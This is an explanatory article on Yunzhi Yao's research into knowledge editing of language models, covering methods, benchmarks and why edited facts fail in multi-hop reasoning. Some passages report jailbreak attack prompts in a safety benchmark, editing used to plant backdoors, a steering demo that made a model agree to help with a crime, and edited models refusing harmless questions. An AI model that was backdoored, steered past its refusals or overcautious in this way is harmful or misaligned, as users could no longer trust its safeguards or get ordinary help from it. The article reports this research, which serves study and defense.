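# Yunzhi Yao on what knowledge editing can and cannot fix in language models

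## Who is Yunzhi Yao, and what is knowledge editing?

Yunzhi Yao is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He did doctoral research at Zhejiang University in China, and his main subject has been knowledge editing, which means changing what a trained language model answers about a chosen fact without retraining it or changing its other answers. For example, if a company appoints a new chief executive and a model still gives the old name, a researcher could use knowledge editing to try to correct that one answer.

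His first large contribution was *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared nine editing methods and a fine-tuning baseline under the same conditions. It appeared at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. He then co-wrote *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a long survey with its own benchmark. Yao also taught tutorials on the subject at two conferences with Ningyu Zhang, who leads the Zhejiang group, and Shumin Deng of the National University of Singapore. The published outlines are *Editing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and Deng, 2023) and *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and Deng, 2024).

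Two later texts list an affiliation with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Yao was a visitor for a time. One is a May 2025 group blog post by Yao, Chen and colleagues on the shortcomings of the field. The other, *CaKE* by Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), proposes a new editing method.

His present position is harder to establish. The 2024 tutorial biography describes him as a PhD candidate who had interned at Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba. In June 2026, the *Yunzhi Yao* profile on Hugging Face listed Zhejiang University and its language-processing group among his organizations but gave no job title. The *Yunzhi Yao* page in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists eight papers from 2026. Their subjects include memory for AI agents and steering (changing a model's behavior while it runs by adjusting its internal activations). He is not the first author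 of any of the eight, so *CaKE* remains his latest first-author paper on editing on that page.

### How far the texts speak for Yao

Yao wrote none of these texts alone. He shares the lead of the 2023 study with Peng Wang, whom the byline marks as an equal contributor. The 2024 survey has 22 authors, five marked as equal contributors. According to its contribution note, Yao drafted the sections on background, on the definition and methods of editing, and on applications. He and Zekun Xi drafted the experiments and their analysis, and Ningyu Zhang drafted the introduction and the closing discussion.

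This division of work matters for attribution. In the survey's closing discussion, Zhang raises its most basic doubt, whether shifting a model's output probabilities is a useful edit at all. Yao is a co-author of the survey. For the 2023 tutorial, Zhang and colleagues assigned Yao the software session and the methods that rewrite a model's weights. The following year they gave him all the methods as well as the software. Zhang introduced the subject and led the discussion of open problems both times. The blog post has six authors, with Yao listed first, and they call it "only a progress report."

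### The problem

A large language model learns from a vast body of text and stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it answers a question. These numbers stop changing when training ends, so the model cannot keep up with events. In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues describe this as one obstacle to practical use. They also cite models' tendency to hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements. Training a new model would address outdated facts but is very expensive, and the 2023 study presents editing as a way to avoid that expense.

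In the background section he drafted for the 2024 survey, Yao compares knowledge editing with five alternatives. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can make a model forget what it had learned. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and supplies relevant documents with the question, but these often contain irrelevant material that misleads the model, and Yao calls the approach a temporary solution. He rates knowledge editing as the only one of the six techniques that offers precise control over what changes. That precision is the goal of editing, and much of Yao's work tests whether particular methods achieve it.

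### What counts as an edit

Yao and colleagues define the task in 2023 as follows. Let *f* be the model before the edit, a function from inputs to answers. An edit consists of an input *x*ₑ and a desired answer *y*ₑ that the model does not yet give, so *f*(*x*ₑ) ≠ *y*ₑ. Around the edit lies a set of inputs that it ought to affect, the in-scope set *I*(*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ), which usually holds *x*ₑ itself and its rewordings. Inputs unrelated to the edit form the out-of-scope set *O*(*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ). The edited model *f*′ should then satisfy two conditions:

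*f*′(*x*) = *y*ₑ for every *x* in *I*(*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ)

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *O*(*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ)

The new answer does not have to be true. CounterFact, one of the two datasets in the 2023 study, deliberately uses false answers, which make a harder test because the unedited model gives them low scores. In the 2024 survey, Yao also widens the task from replacing answers to include inserting facts the model lacked and erasing facts, such as a private address.

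The study's running example is about a man named Watts Humphrey. When asked which university he attended, the model answers Trinity College, and the edit changes this answer to the University of Michigan. The study then applies four tests to the edit.

Reliability is the share of edited questions to which the model now gives the new answer. A tester repeats the original question, "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", and the model passes if its most probable answer is the University of Michigan. Some earlier work scored edits by rises in the new answer's probability, but Yao and Xi object in the survey that a user needs the model to produce that answer.

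Generalization is the same share measured on reworded questions, such as "At which university did Humphrey study?" In the ZsRE dataset, the rewordings came from back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back. Most differ from the original by only a few words, so this is a fairly easy test. The 2024 survey combines generalization and reliability into a single score called edit success.

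Locality measures the share of answers that stay the same on questions the edit should not affect. Editing Humphrey's university, for example, should not change the model's answers about his nationality or about another person's university. The test compares these answers with the model's own earlier answers rather than with the truth, so a model that named the wrong university for the other person before the edit must give the same wrong answer afterwards to pass. The 2023 study also includes a harder version, which places the edited statement before an unrelated question. If "Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan" comes first, a badly edited model may say that the next person went to Michigan too.

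The 2023 study introduced portability, a measure of whether the edited model also answers correctly about what follows from the new fact. For example, before the edit, the answer to "In which city did Humphrey live during his university studies?" was Dublin. After it, the answer should be Ann Arbor, where the University of Michigan is.

The formal definition doesn't allow for Ann Arbor as an answer. The two conditions above permit only the edited answer, the University of Michigan, or the old answer, Dublin. The 2024 survey's version is stricter, since it requires all knowledge other than the edited fact to stay exactly as it was. Taken literally, that would require the model to still place Humphrey in Dublin after the edit changed his university to Michigan. Yao and colleagues work around this by adding a separate set of questions, *P*(*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ), each with its own correct answer, and measuring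 the model's accuracy on that set.

To build questions like the one about Ann Arbor, the researchers first had the model supply a fact linked to the new answer (the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor), and GPT-4 then turned that fact into a question about the original subject. They dropped cases in which the model could not complete the linking fact by itself, and human evaluators checked the rest. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to mean that the model lacked the linking fact.

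Portability has two other parts. One replaces the subject with an alias, such as "ping pang" for table tennis. The other reverses the relation. For example, after an edit that makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, the model should name Nebaioth when asked for Babur's son. The Humphrey edit would not suit the reversal test because "Who attended the University of Michigan?" has many correct answers, so the researchers picked relations such as spouse and parent.

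### How the methods work

The simplest way to edit a model is to leave its weights alone and store the new fact somewhere else. SERAC stores edits in an external memory and adds two small helper models. The first is a classifier that checks whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, the second answers using the edit; otherwise the original model answers. In the 2023 experiments, the helper that answered in place of GPT-J had 162 million parameters, compared with GPT-J's 6 billion. IKE puts the new fact into the original model's prompt, along with 32 worked examples that show the model when to repeat a new fact, when to apply it to a rewording and when to ignore it.

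A second family of methods freezes the model's existing parameters and adds new ones. T-Patcher adds a neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake and trains it to respond only to that mistake. GRACE keeps a codebook, a table of stored internal states. When the model's state during a question matches an entry for an edited fact, GRACE swaps in the stored replacement. Since every new fact may need new parameters, Yao asks in the survey how far such methods can grow.

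MEND changes the model's own weights and uses a second network to compute the change. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to make the desired answer more likely. MEND's second network is trained to convert that gradient into a weight change that has the desired effect and disturbs little else. To keep this network manageable, MEND breaks the gradient into much smaller pieces. Training took Yao and colleagues more than seven hours on one dataset, after which ten edits took about half a second.

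Locate-then-edit methods, of which ROME and MEMIT are the best known, first look for the weights that hold a fact and then rewrite them by direct calculation. They depend on a particular picture of how a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, stores what it has learned. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between the words of a text, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position. Yao writes the feed-forward network in the survey as

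FFN(*x*) = ReLU(*x* · *W*₁ + *b*₁) · *W*₂ + *b*₂

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that this works like a memory, with keys in the first matrix and values in the second. The input is a query that activates the keys it matches, and the output is the sum of the corresponding values, each weighted by how active its key is.

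ROME applies this picture to whole facts. The key stands for a subject, here Watts Humphrey, and the value for what the model has stored about him. To choose a layer, ROME first uses causal tracing, which estimates how much each internal state contributes to the answer. It then computes a new value that leads the model to answer "University of Michigan," and changes the second matrix so that the Humphrey key retrieves it. ROME finds this change by solving a least-squares problem with the constraint that the Humphrey key must return the new value exactly, while the outputs for other keys should move as little as possible. It estimates what those other keys look like from statistics gathered beforehand on a large sample of Wikipedia text. The solution is a rank-one change, meaning that the matrix added to the original is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

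ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT extends the calculation to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). AlphaEdit, a later method in the same line, removes any part of the change that would alter the outputs for knowledge it is meant to preserve, then applies the rest.

The evidence that facts are stored in particular weights is mixed, as Yao's own survey shows. Causal tracing located factual knowledge mainly in the feed-forward networks of early layers. Damai Dai and colleagues, using a different technique, located it in a small group of neurons near the top of the model. Other researchers doubted that such neurons store knowledge in any ordinary sense. By 2025 Yao and colleagues were citing work which found that where tracing locates a fact does not predict how well an edit there will succeed. If that is right, a successful edit is poor evidence that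 the fact was stored in the weights it changed.

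## What does Yao think editing can fix?

Yao's experiments give good evidence that editing can replace the answer to a single factual question. The evidence is weaker for harmful replies, and weakest for opinions, private information and bias. But in the applications section he drafted for the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, Yao treats all of these as targets for editing, and suggests that it could also give personal AI agents lasting values and rules.

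### Single facts

In 2023 Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J with questions from the ZsRE dataset. The model gave the new answer to 99.18% of the edited questions after ROME edits and 99.23% after MEMIT edits. On reworded questions, the scores fell to 94.90% for ROME and 87.16% for MEMIT. IKE, which changes only the prompt, scored above 99% on both tests. Three of the nine methods (KE, CaliNet and Knowledge Neurons) scored below 23%, although they work acceptably on smaller models.

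The high scores did not carry over to every model. On OPT-13B, ROME's reliability fell to 22.23% and MEMIT's to 7.95%. Size was not the cause, since ROME reached 99.34% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. The trouble lay in the calculation that produces the edit, which for ROME has the form

*W*′ = *W* + *u*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Here *W* is the weight matrix, *k* is the key for the subject, and *u* is a column of numbers scaled so that *k* returns the new value. *C* summarizes the keys that the model produces for other text. Multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that those keys use heavily. But some matrices have no inverse, just as no number can undo multiplication by zero, and OPT-13B produced one. Yao and colleagues tried an approximate solution, but it also worked poorly. MEMIT did worse than ROME because it relies on such calculations in several layers. IKE needs no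 inverse and still reached 70%. A near-perfect score on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

The 2024 survey introduced KnowEdit, a benchmark of six datasets, and used it to test eight methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. One dataset holds facts added to Wikidata, a public database of facts, after July 2022, so that each edit adds something new. The second is an extended version of ZsRE, and the third contains false answers about popular subjects. For WikiBio, GPT-3 wrote 238 short biographies and annotators marked the false sentences. Each edit replaces a false sentence with the matching one from Wikipedia. The last two, ConvSent and Sanitation, cover a chatbot's sentiment about a topic and the removal of private facts.

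Some of the methods are new to this comparison. ICE puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. AdaLoRA trains a small set of added weights. FT-L and FT-M fine-tune a single feed-forward layer. The table gives edit success in percent.

| Method | New facts | ZsRE | False answers | WikiBio | Sentiment | Private facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
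| ICE | 60.7 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 95.5 | 52.8 | 72.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.9 | 2.5 |
| MEND | 95.8 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 97.2 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 45.8 | 85.0 |
| MEMIT | 97.1 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 94.4 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| FT-L | 55.8 | 53.9 | 45.2 | 66.3 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 75.0 |

Six of the eight methods scored above 95% on new facts, and seven scored above 93% on WikiBio. In the WikiBio test, human annotators had already found each false sentence, and Wikipedia supplied the correct one. Editing can replace a hallucination that somebody has noticed, but this test doesn't measure whether the model will hallucinate something else later.

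In the survey, Yao sets editing apart from fine-tuning, yet he and Zekun Xi report that FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, performed best overall. FT-M trains the same layer as FT-L and differs only in its training objective. FT-L raises the probability of every word of the answer at once, from the last position of the question, while FT-M trains on the answer word by word, as ordinary fine-tuning does. This change raised success on new facts from 55.8% to 100%. The 2023 study used FT-L as its fine-tuning baseline, so some of the advantage it found for specialized editing methods probably came from a weak comparison.

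When edits failed on ZsRE, the most common fault was an answer that mixed parts of the old answer with parts of the new one. Even when edited models answer the edited question correctly, they often fail on questions that depend on the new fact. Yao cites one practical gain, a system called MedEdit that raised accuracy on medical questions from 44.46% to 48.54%, but adds that "substantially more work is needed" before edits reliably improve a model's performance on real tasks.

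Yao has also helped extend editing to errors in logic and language. The *Yunzhi Yao* page in the ACL Anthology lists CKnowEdit, a 2025 dataset he co-wrote for correcting both these and factual errors that models make in Chinese. It includes material from classical texts, idioms and an internet forum.

### What an edit costs

Editing is supposed to take less computation than retraining. In 2023, Yao and colleagues measured how long each method took to make ten edits to GPT-J. MEND took about half a second and SERAC five or six seconds. ROME took 147 seconds on CounterFact and 183 on ZsRE. T-Patcher took about half an hour.

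These times exclude preparation. MEND needed seven hours of training with more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, and SERAC needed over 36 hours on three graphics processors. ROME and MEMIT require no training, but gathering the statistics in *C* can take hours to days.

A developer does this preparation once per model, so the average time per edit depends on how many edits follow. In the seven hours MEND takes to train, ROME could make roughly 1,400 to 1,700 edits if its statistics were ready. For a developer with one wrong answer to correct, almost all the time goes to preparation. That is still little time compared with training a large model from scratch, so the claim that editing is efficient holds for that comparison. The claim is much less clear when editing is compared with a short run of fine-tuning such as FT-M, which the 2023 study did not time.

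### Harmful replies

ROME and MEMIT need a single subject, such as Watts Humphrey, whose stored facts they can look up and rewrite. A request for help with a crime has no such subject, so researchers cannot apply these methods directly. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that doesn't need one. Yao is the sixth of the paper's ten authors.

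Their method, DINM, works from one example, consisting of a harmful request, an unsafe reply and a safe reply. It runs both replies through the model and compares the internal states, *h*, layer by layer. It then picks the layer ℓ where they differ most, which is the one that maximizes

‖*h*ℓ(safe) − *h*ℓ(unsafe)‖

DINM adjusts only the second feed-forward matrix in that layer, the same part of the network that ROME rewrites. A few training steps make the safe reply more probable, and a penalty discourages any change in the model's answer to an ordinary question. DINM also ends every request with a fixed sentence telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

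To test it, the researchers built a benchmark called SafeEdit. They used GPT-4 to write 540 harmful questions in nine categories and combined these with 48 attack prompts, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. After each edit, they used a classifier with about 97% accuracy to check whether the model replied safely to questions and attack prompts that the edit had not used. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the average share of safe replies about doubled, from 43.51% to 86.74%. Mistral-7B started at 47.30% and reached 96.84%. An edit based on one category, such as offensive content, also protected against others, such as physical harm.

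Part of that gain came from the added sentence. On Mistral, the sentence alone raised the average across all five safety measures from about 46% to 72%. The weight change alone raised it to 80%, and the two together raised it to 97%. Editing a random layer instead lowered the combined result to 68%, which is better evidence for locating before editing than the work on facts has produced.

Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with two common forms of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on safe replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. On a separate test set, LLaMA2-7B-Chat gave safe replies 92% of the time after DINM, 84% after DPO and 81% after supervised fine-tuning. For Mistral, the figures were 97%, 94% and 88%. DINM used a single example, while DPO needed a large dataset.

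The Mistral comparison may make DINM look better than it is, however. The model's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 51% to 6% after DPO, to 10% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 43% after DINM. The first two drops are steep enough to suggest that the safety training was badly tuned, and a competent developer would not have released either of those models.

DINM had side effects of its own. Some edited models refused harmless questions. When a tester asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the usual reply was an apology and a statement that the model had no opinions. Edited models also tended to produce repetitive text.

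The researchers suggest that DINM partly erases the source of harmful replies, while ordinary safety training leaves it in place and bypasses it. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to measure toxicity in the weights. On Mistral, DINM lowered the measured toxicity of the edited region by 2.72%, while the two kinds of safety training hardly changed it. Such a small reduction is weak evidence of erasure, and the researchers call the mechanism hypothetical.

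### Sentiment, private facts and bias

Editing did worst in the last two columns of the KnowEdit table. In the sentiment task, the goal might be to make a chatbot more positive about bananas. A reply counts only if it has the intended sentiment and stays on topic. No method scored above 63%, and the seven methods other than SERAC scored between 44.8% and 52.8%. According to Zhang and colleagues, SERAC had handled this task perfectly on small models. In 2023 Yao had already included opinions, emotions and beliefs in the scope of editing, while admitting that researchers had barely explored them.

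In the privacy task, an edited model should answer "I don't know" to a question such as "What is John Smith's address?" ROME succeeded in 85% of cases but preserved only 50% of the answers that should have stayed the same. FT-M succeeded in 75.0% and preserved 47%, while ICE succeeded in 72.5% and preserved 57%. SERAC, MEND and FT-L never succeeded. The test has only 80 cases. It checks only the model's output, so a model that passes may still hold the address in its weights. Yao's applications section calls for methods that remove private information in a way that others can verify.

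The same section also notes that most editing methods for safer text work at the level of words, suppressing those that look toxic. Yao points out that this can remove safe uses too. For example, a model that avoids the word "bomb" cannot tell someone not to build one. He would prefer methods that act on the meaning of a reply. DINM, published two months after the survey first appeared, is designed to do this.

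Yao also sees limits to how well editing can fix bias. His example is a model that reads about Anita's law office and continues with "Anita is a nurse." He reviews several editing methods that reduced gender bias on standard tests, but warns that such tests may miss bias that depends on context or common sense. When bias runs through the training data, he writes, developers also need to select their data more carefully and reconsider the model's design.

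### Who can make an edit

Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or internal states. In 2023 Yao and colleagues noted that users could reach ChatGPT and GPT-4 only through an interface, so only the supplier can use ROME, MEND or DINM on such models. They saw promise in methods that work through the prompt. Customers of a closed model are limited to techniques like IKE, which must supply the correction again with each question.

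Anyone can edit an open model, including people with bad intentions. The 2023 study warns that malicious editing could make a model produce harmful output, and calls for safeguards without specifying any. In the survey, Yao cites work that used editing to plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers for behavior an attacker has chosen. Elsewhere in the survey, he counts permanence as a strength of weight changes, because a user who holds the weights cannot simply bypass them. That permanence would also make a malicious edit hard to bypass.

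### From editing to steering

Yao's group has since devoted much of its work on behavior to steering, which does not change the model's weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released *EasyEdit2*, a software toolkit for steering, with Yao as the seventh of ten authors. The group's first toolkit, EasyEdit, made permanent changes of fixed strength, while EasyEdit2 lets a user strengthen, weaken or turn off an intervention while the model runs.

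In the toolkit's main method, the user supplies pairs of examples, such as polite and toxic replies. The software averages the difference between the model's internal activations on the two sides to get a steering vector, then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model generates text. On Gemma-2-9B, the method raised the share of non-toxic outputs from 58% to 65% and the share of positive ones from 59% to 73%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a different steering method gave the best safety result, a rise from 58% to 73%. The gains are modest, and they come from different tests than SafeEdit, so they don't show whether steering beats DINM.

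Xu and colleagues warn that a stronger steering setting does not always work better and can make a model unstable. They also show how easily steering can do harm. In their demonstration of safety control, they got a model that had refused to help with a crime to agree.

A later study that Yao co-wrote examines why strength causes trouble. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and weight changes into one equation:

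*h*′ = (*W* + *m*₁Δ*W*)*h* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*)

A layer takes in the activations *h* and outputs *h*′. Fine-tuning changes the layer's weights *W* and constants *b*, while steering changes only *b*. The multipliers *m*₁ and *m*₂ set the strength of these changes. The researchers varied that strength on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured preference and utility. Preference is how far the model leans toward the intended trait, for example a positive restaurant review over a negative one. Utility is its ability to write a coherent review of either kind.

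All the types of intervention behaved alike. As strength increased, preference rose steadily and then leveled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and then fell. The proposed explanation is that training confines a model's activations to a limited region, and a strong intervention moves them outside it, where later layers can no longer process them well. Curves based on this idea fitted the measurements closely. However, the study's measure of utility is narrow because it uses the probability of two prepared answers rather than everything the model might write.

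If the result holds more widely, switching from editing to steering does not avoid the trade-off between control and quality. It does make the strength of the intervention easier to adjust. The experiments concern traits such as power-seeking, so they don't show that editing one fact with ROME causes the same loss of quality.

Xu and colleagues also propose a training method, SPLIT, which rewards preference and utility together. They report consistent improvement, but on the score that combines the intended trait, fluency and instruction-following, SPLIT came first in four of six comparisons. It lost narrowly to an existing method in the other two, both on Gemma. They say they have left its use on safety-critical content largely unexplored.

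## Why can a model repeat an edited fact but not reason with it?

After an edit, a model that gives the new answer often cannot reason from it. Yao has worked on this limit of knowledge editing more than on any other. Yao and colleagues measured it in 2023 with their portability test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPT-J.

| Method | Alias of the subject | Reversed relation | One further step |
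|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 73.0 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| SERAC | 17.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| T-Patcher | 96.7 | 33.6 | 3.1 |
| MEND | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| IKE | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |

ROME scores low on aliases, probably because it uses the subject as a key and another name for the same subject produces a different key. Yao and colleagues concluded that most methods edit a relation in only one direction. For example, an edit that makes Babur the father of Nebaioth changes the model's answers about Nebaioth but often not its answers about Babur.

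IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, did far better than ROME on aliases and reversals. But its lead shrank to about four points on questions that required combining the new fact with another, such as which city Watts Humphrey lived in as a student. GPT-J got nearly half of these questions wrong, even though the new fact was in the prompt and the model had already learned the other one. So part of the difficulty is in combining facts, whether the new one is in the prompt or in the model's weights.

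An edit's ripple effects are the other facts that should change as a result. For example, an edit that changes the president of the United States should also change the model's answer about who the First Lady is. On the 2024 KnowEdit benchmark, Zhang and colleagues again found low portability for every method. FT-M answered correctly for all the newly added facts but for only 65% of the questions that depended on them. For ROME, the figures were 97% and 55%.

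Tests that only reword the question can hide this failure. In their May 2025 blog post, Yao and colleagues note that AlphaEdit scored 91.13% on paraphrases with Llama-3-8B, in a test that applied edits one after another to the same model. They argue that such scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model that has learned the name of a company's new chief executive answers "Who is the CEO of X?" correctly. But it often gives the old name or a confused answer when the fact comes up in a story or a multi-hop question, which requires chaining two or more facts. Measurements in *CaKE* support this example, with AlphaEdit answering only 10% of multi-hop questions correctly on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B.

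### Looking for the fact inside the model

One possible cause is that locate-then-edit methods may not find where a fact is stored. The survey's analysis, which Yao helped to draft, used causal tracing on three questions about the Japanese pop group SMAP: where it was formed, what language people speak in the country where it was formed, and what type of group it is. The second question depends on the first, so tracing should have found similar locations for those two and a different one for the third, but it found roughly the same layers for all three.

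In a larger test, the layers that tracing located overlapped about as much for unrelated facts as for related ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that tracing seems to locate the area for an entity, such as SMAP, rather than a whole fact about it. The test is coarse, since two facts could occupy different neurons in the same layer, but it undermines the idea that rewriting the traced layer updates everything that depends on the fact.

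Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked instead for the whole circuit, the set of connected model parts that together produce an answer. They treated small models, mainly GPT-2, as networks of feed-forward layers and attention heads, the units that move information between words. They then cut one connection *e* at a time and measured how far the right answer's log probability fell:

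*S*(*e*) = log *P*(*o* | *s*, *r*) − log *P*₋ₑ(*o* | *s*, *r*)

Here *s* is the subject, *r* the relation, *o* the right answer, and *P*₋ₑ the probability after the cut. If the fall was below a threshold, they discarded the connection. The remaining circuit was less than 10% of the network and kept over 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to find it. The score is lenient because an answer counts if it is among the model's ten most probable words. Results also varied, and the circuit for the color inside a fruit kept only 20%.

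For the prompt "The official language of France is," one attention head in layer 14 responds to the word "language." Another, called a mover head, carries information about France to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward network in layer 17 combines their outputs and makes "French" the top answer. A ROME edit adds new information at the subject's position, which a mover head then carries to the end.

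An edited model can answer a direct question about the new fact but can still fail a longer question that depends on it. The researchers changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the capital and the currency of his home country. The edited model answered "China." Before the edit, a mover head extracted the answer to the second step. After the edit, it extracted "China," which dominated the rest of the circuit.

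However, the original model may not have been reasoning in two steps. It also gave the right answer when the researchers deleted the words about a home country, which suggests it had learned to associate Mugler directly with Paris.

### How a two-hop question goes wrong

In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues moved to larger models and followed two-hop questions layer by layer. Their main example is the baseball player Eddie Mathews, whose citizenship they changed from the United States to the United Kingdom. An edited model may answer a direct question about his citizenship correctly and still complete "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is" with "Washington D.C." According to their account, an unedited model handles this sentence in three stages:

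1. Early layers work out the country, at the end of the phrase about Mathews's citizenship.
2. Middle layers carry the country and the relation "capital" to the last word of the sentence.
3. Later layers use both to find the capital.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. When it answered such questions correctly, the researchers first detected the country around layer 6 on average. Information about the country reached the last word around layer 13, and the final answer appeared around layer 19.

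An edit confined to one layer can miss this process. Yao and colleagues describe such edits with a single formula:

output(*x*) = *Wx* + *G*(*x*) · *δ*(*x*)

*W* is the original weight matrix and *δ*(*x*) is the change made by the edit. *G*(*x*) is a gate that equals 1 when the input *x* matches the edited subject and 0 otherwise.

In the experiments, ROME edited layer 5. Suppose the edit had changed the capital of the United States to Boston. The question about Mathews never mentions the United States, and the model has not yet worked out the country when it reaches layer 5. The edit therefore does not activate, and the later layers retrieve Washington from their unedited weights. An edit to an early layer has no effect when the model needs the edited fact only at the second hop.

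A late edit has the opposite problem. WISE, a method Yao co-developed, stores edits in a second copy of a late layer's weights and switches to that copy when a question matches an edit. If the edit concerns Mathews's citizenship, the early layers still retrieve the United States from the old weights, and the model has usually computed the answer, Washington, before the question reaches the edited layer.

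Yao and colleagues tested the timing explanation by comparing edits to the first and second facts in a chain. On Llama-3-8B, ROME did better when the edited fact came first (17%, against 8% when it came second), while WISE did better when it came second (67%, against 50%). Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. But ROME's early-layer edits should work when the edited fact comes first, and they scored only 17% there, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

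To test whether models use the three stages, the researchers replaced internal states at the last word and checked whether the answer changed. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the state representing France with one for China and expected "Renminbi." Such swaps worked in 85% of cases on Llama and 97% on Qwen. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital," worked in only about 56% and 55%, so the evidence is stronger for the country's role than for the relation's.

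They also studied questions that unedited models got wrong despite knowing both facts. In one of the two kinds of failure they found, the model could use the second fact when other first steps led to it, but not when this one did. In Llama, the country reached the last word in 60% of these cases, but the right answer appeared in only 23%. The researchers suspected that the signal was too weak. They strengthened it by back-patching, which feeds a later layer's state into an earlier layer so that the model processes it again, and this corrected many of the answers.

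In the other cases, the model never used the second fact, regardless of what came before it. Information about the country reached the last word in only 18% of these cases, and typically not until layer 21. Copying the country's internal state directly to the last word usually worked better here than back-patching. These repairs are good evidence for the diagnosis because changing the suspected cause corrects the answer.

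Most of this evidence comes from unedited models, which suggests that edited models have a weakness that was there before editing. The evidence from edited models is more limited. In the Mathews example, the model answered "Moscow" after editing with MEMIT, "Birmingham" with AlphaEdit and "not known" with plain fine-tuning. In that case, the signal for the country at the last word was weaker with MEMIT or AlphaEdit than with the new method.

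This is hard to reconcile with the Mugler case, where the edited country was too strong. The two studies used different models, so both descriptions may be correct, but no single account yet explains every failure.

### Training a model to use the new fact

The method that Yao and colleagues propose, CaKE (circuit-aware knowledge editing), doesn't pick out a layer. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and applies it across all layers. The training objective is ordinary, and the new element is the data. For an edit that makes a person a citizen of Japan, the model trains on three kinds of text:

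- plain statements of the fact and paraphrases of them
- puzzles that require the new fact late in the reasoning, for example by giving three people clothes of different colors and asking for the citizenship of the person in green
- puzzles that require a further step from the new fact, for example by placing Japan on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, then asking which page shows the person's country

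The colors and page numbers are arbitrary, so the training data do not reveal the answers to the test questions. Another language model, GLM-4-plus, wrote most of the material from templates, at a cost of about $20 for the whole dataset.

The researchers tested the method on MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain two to four facts. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in percent. MQuAKE-CF uses false answers, and MQuAKE-T uses facts that changed over time. IFMET edits both early and late layers.

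| Method | Single steps, MQuAKE-CF | Multi-hop, MQuAKE-CF | Multi-hop, MQuAKE-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 62.9 |
| MeLLo | 16.5 | 16.1 | 50.1 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| IFMET | 81.9 | 23.2 | 46.1 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 |

CaKE more than doubled the best competing method's multi-hop score on MQuAKE-CF. Most of its gain over plain LoRA probably comes from the puzzles, since plain LoRA trains on the bare facts. But some of that gain may come from general practice at two-step questions. The unedited model scored only 27% on multi-hop questions, presumably measured against the old answers, so CaKE seems to have improved the model's ability to answer such questions as well as teaching it the new facts.

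CaKE's advantage over plain LoRA shrinks as models grow. On Llama-3-70B, LoRA scored 53% on MQuAKE-CF and CaKE scored 65%. On MQuAKE-T, LoRA scored 91% and CaKE scored 95%. The researchers lacked the computing power to run ROME and most of the other methods at this size. If the trend continues, larger models may need much less help to use a new fact.

MeLLo, the only retrieval method in the comparison, keeps new facts in an outside memory and prompts the model to split a question into smaller ones and check each answer against that memory. It scored 16% on the 8B model and only 6% on the 70B model. A larger model should do at least as well, but Yao and colleagues report that models had trouble following MeLLo's format. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) also reports that when such a method replaces an intermediate answer with the new fact,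 the model may stop reasoning or switch to a different line of thought. CaKE's win over MeLLo is therefore weak evidence against retrieval in general.

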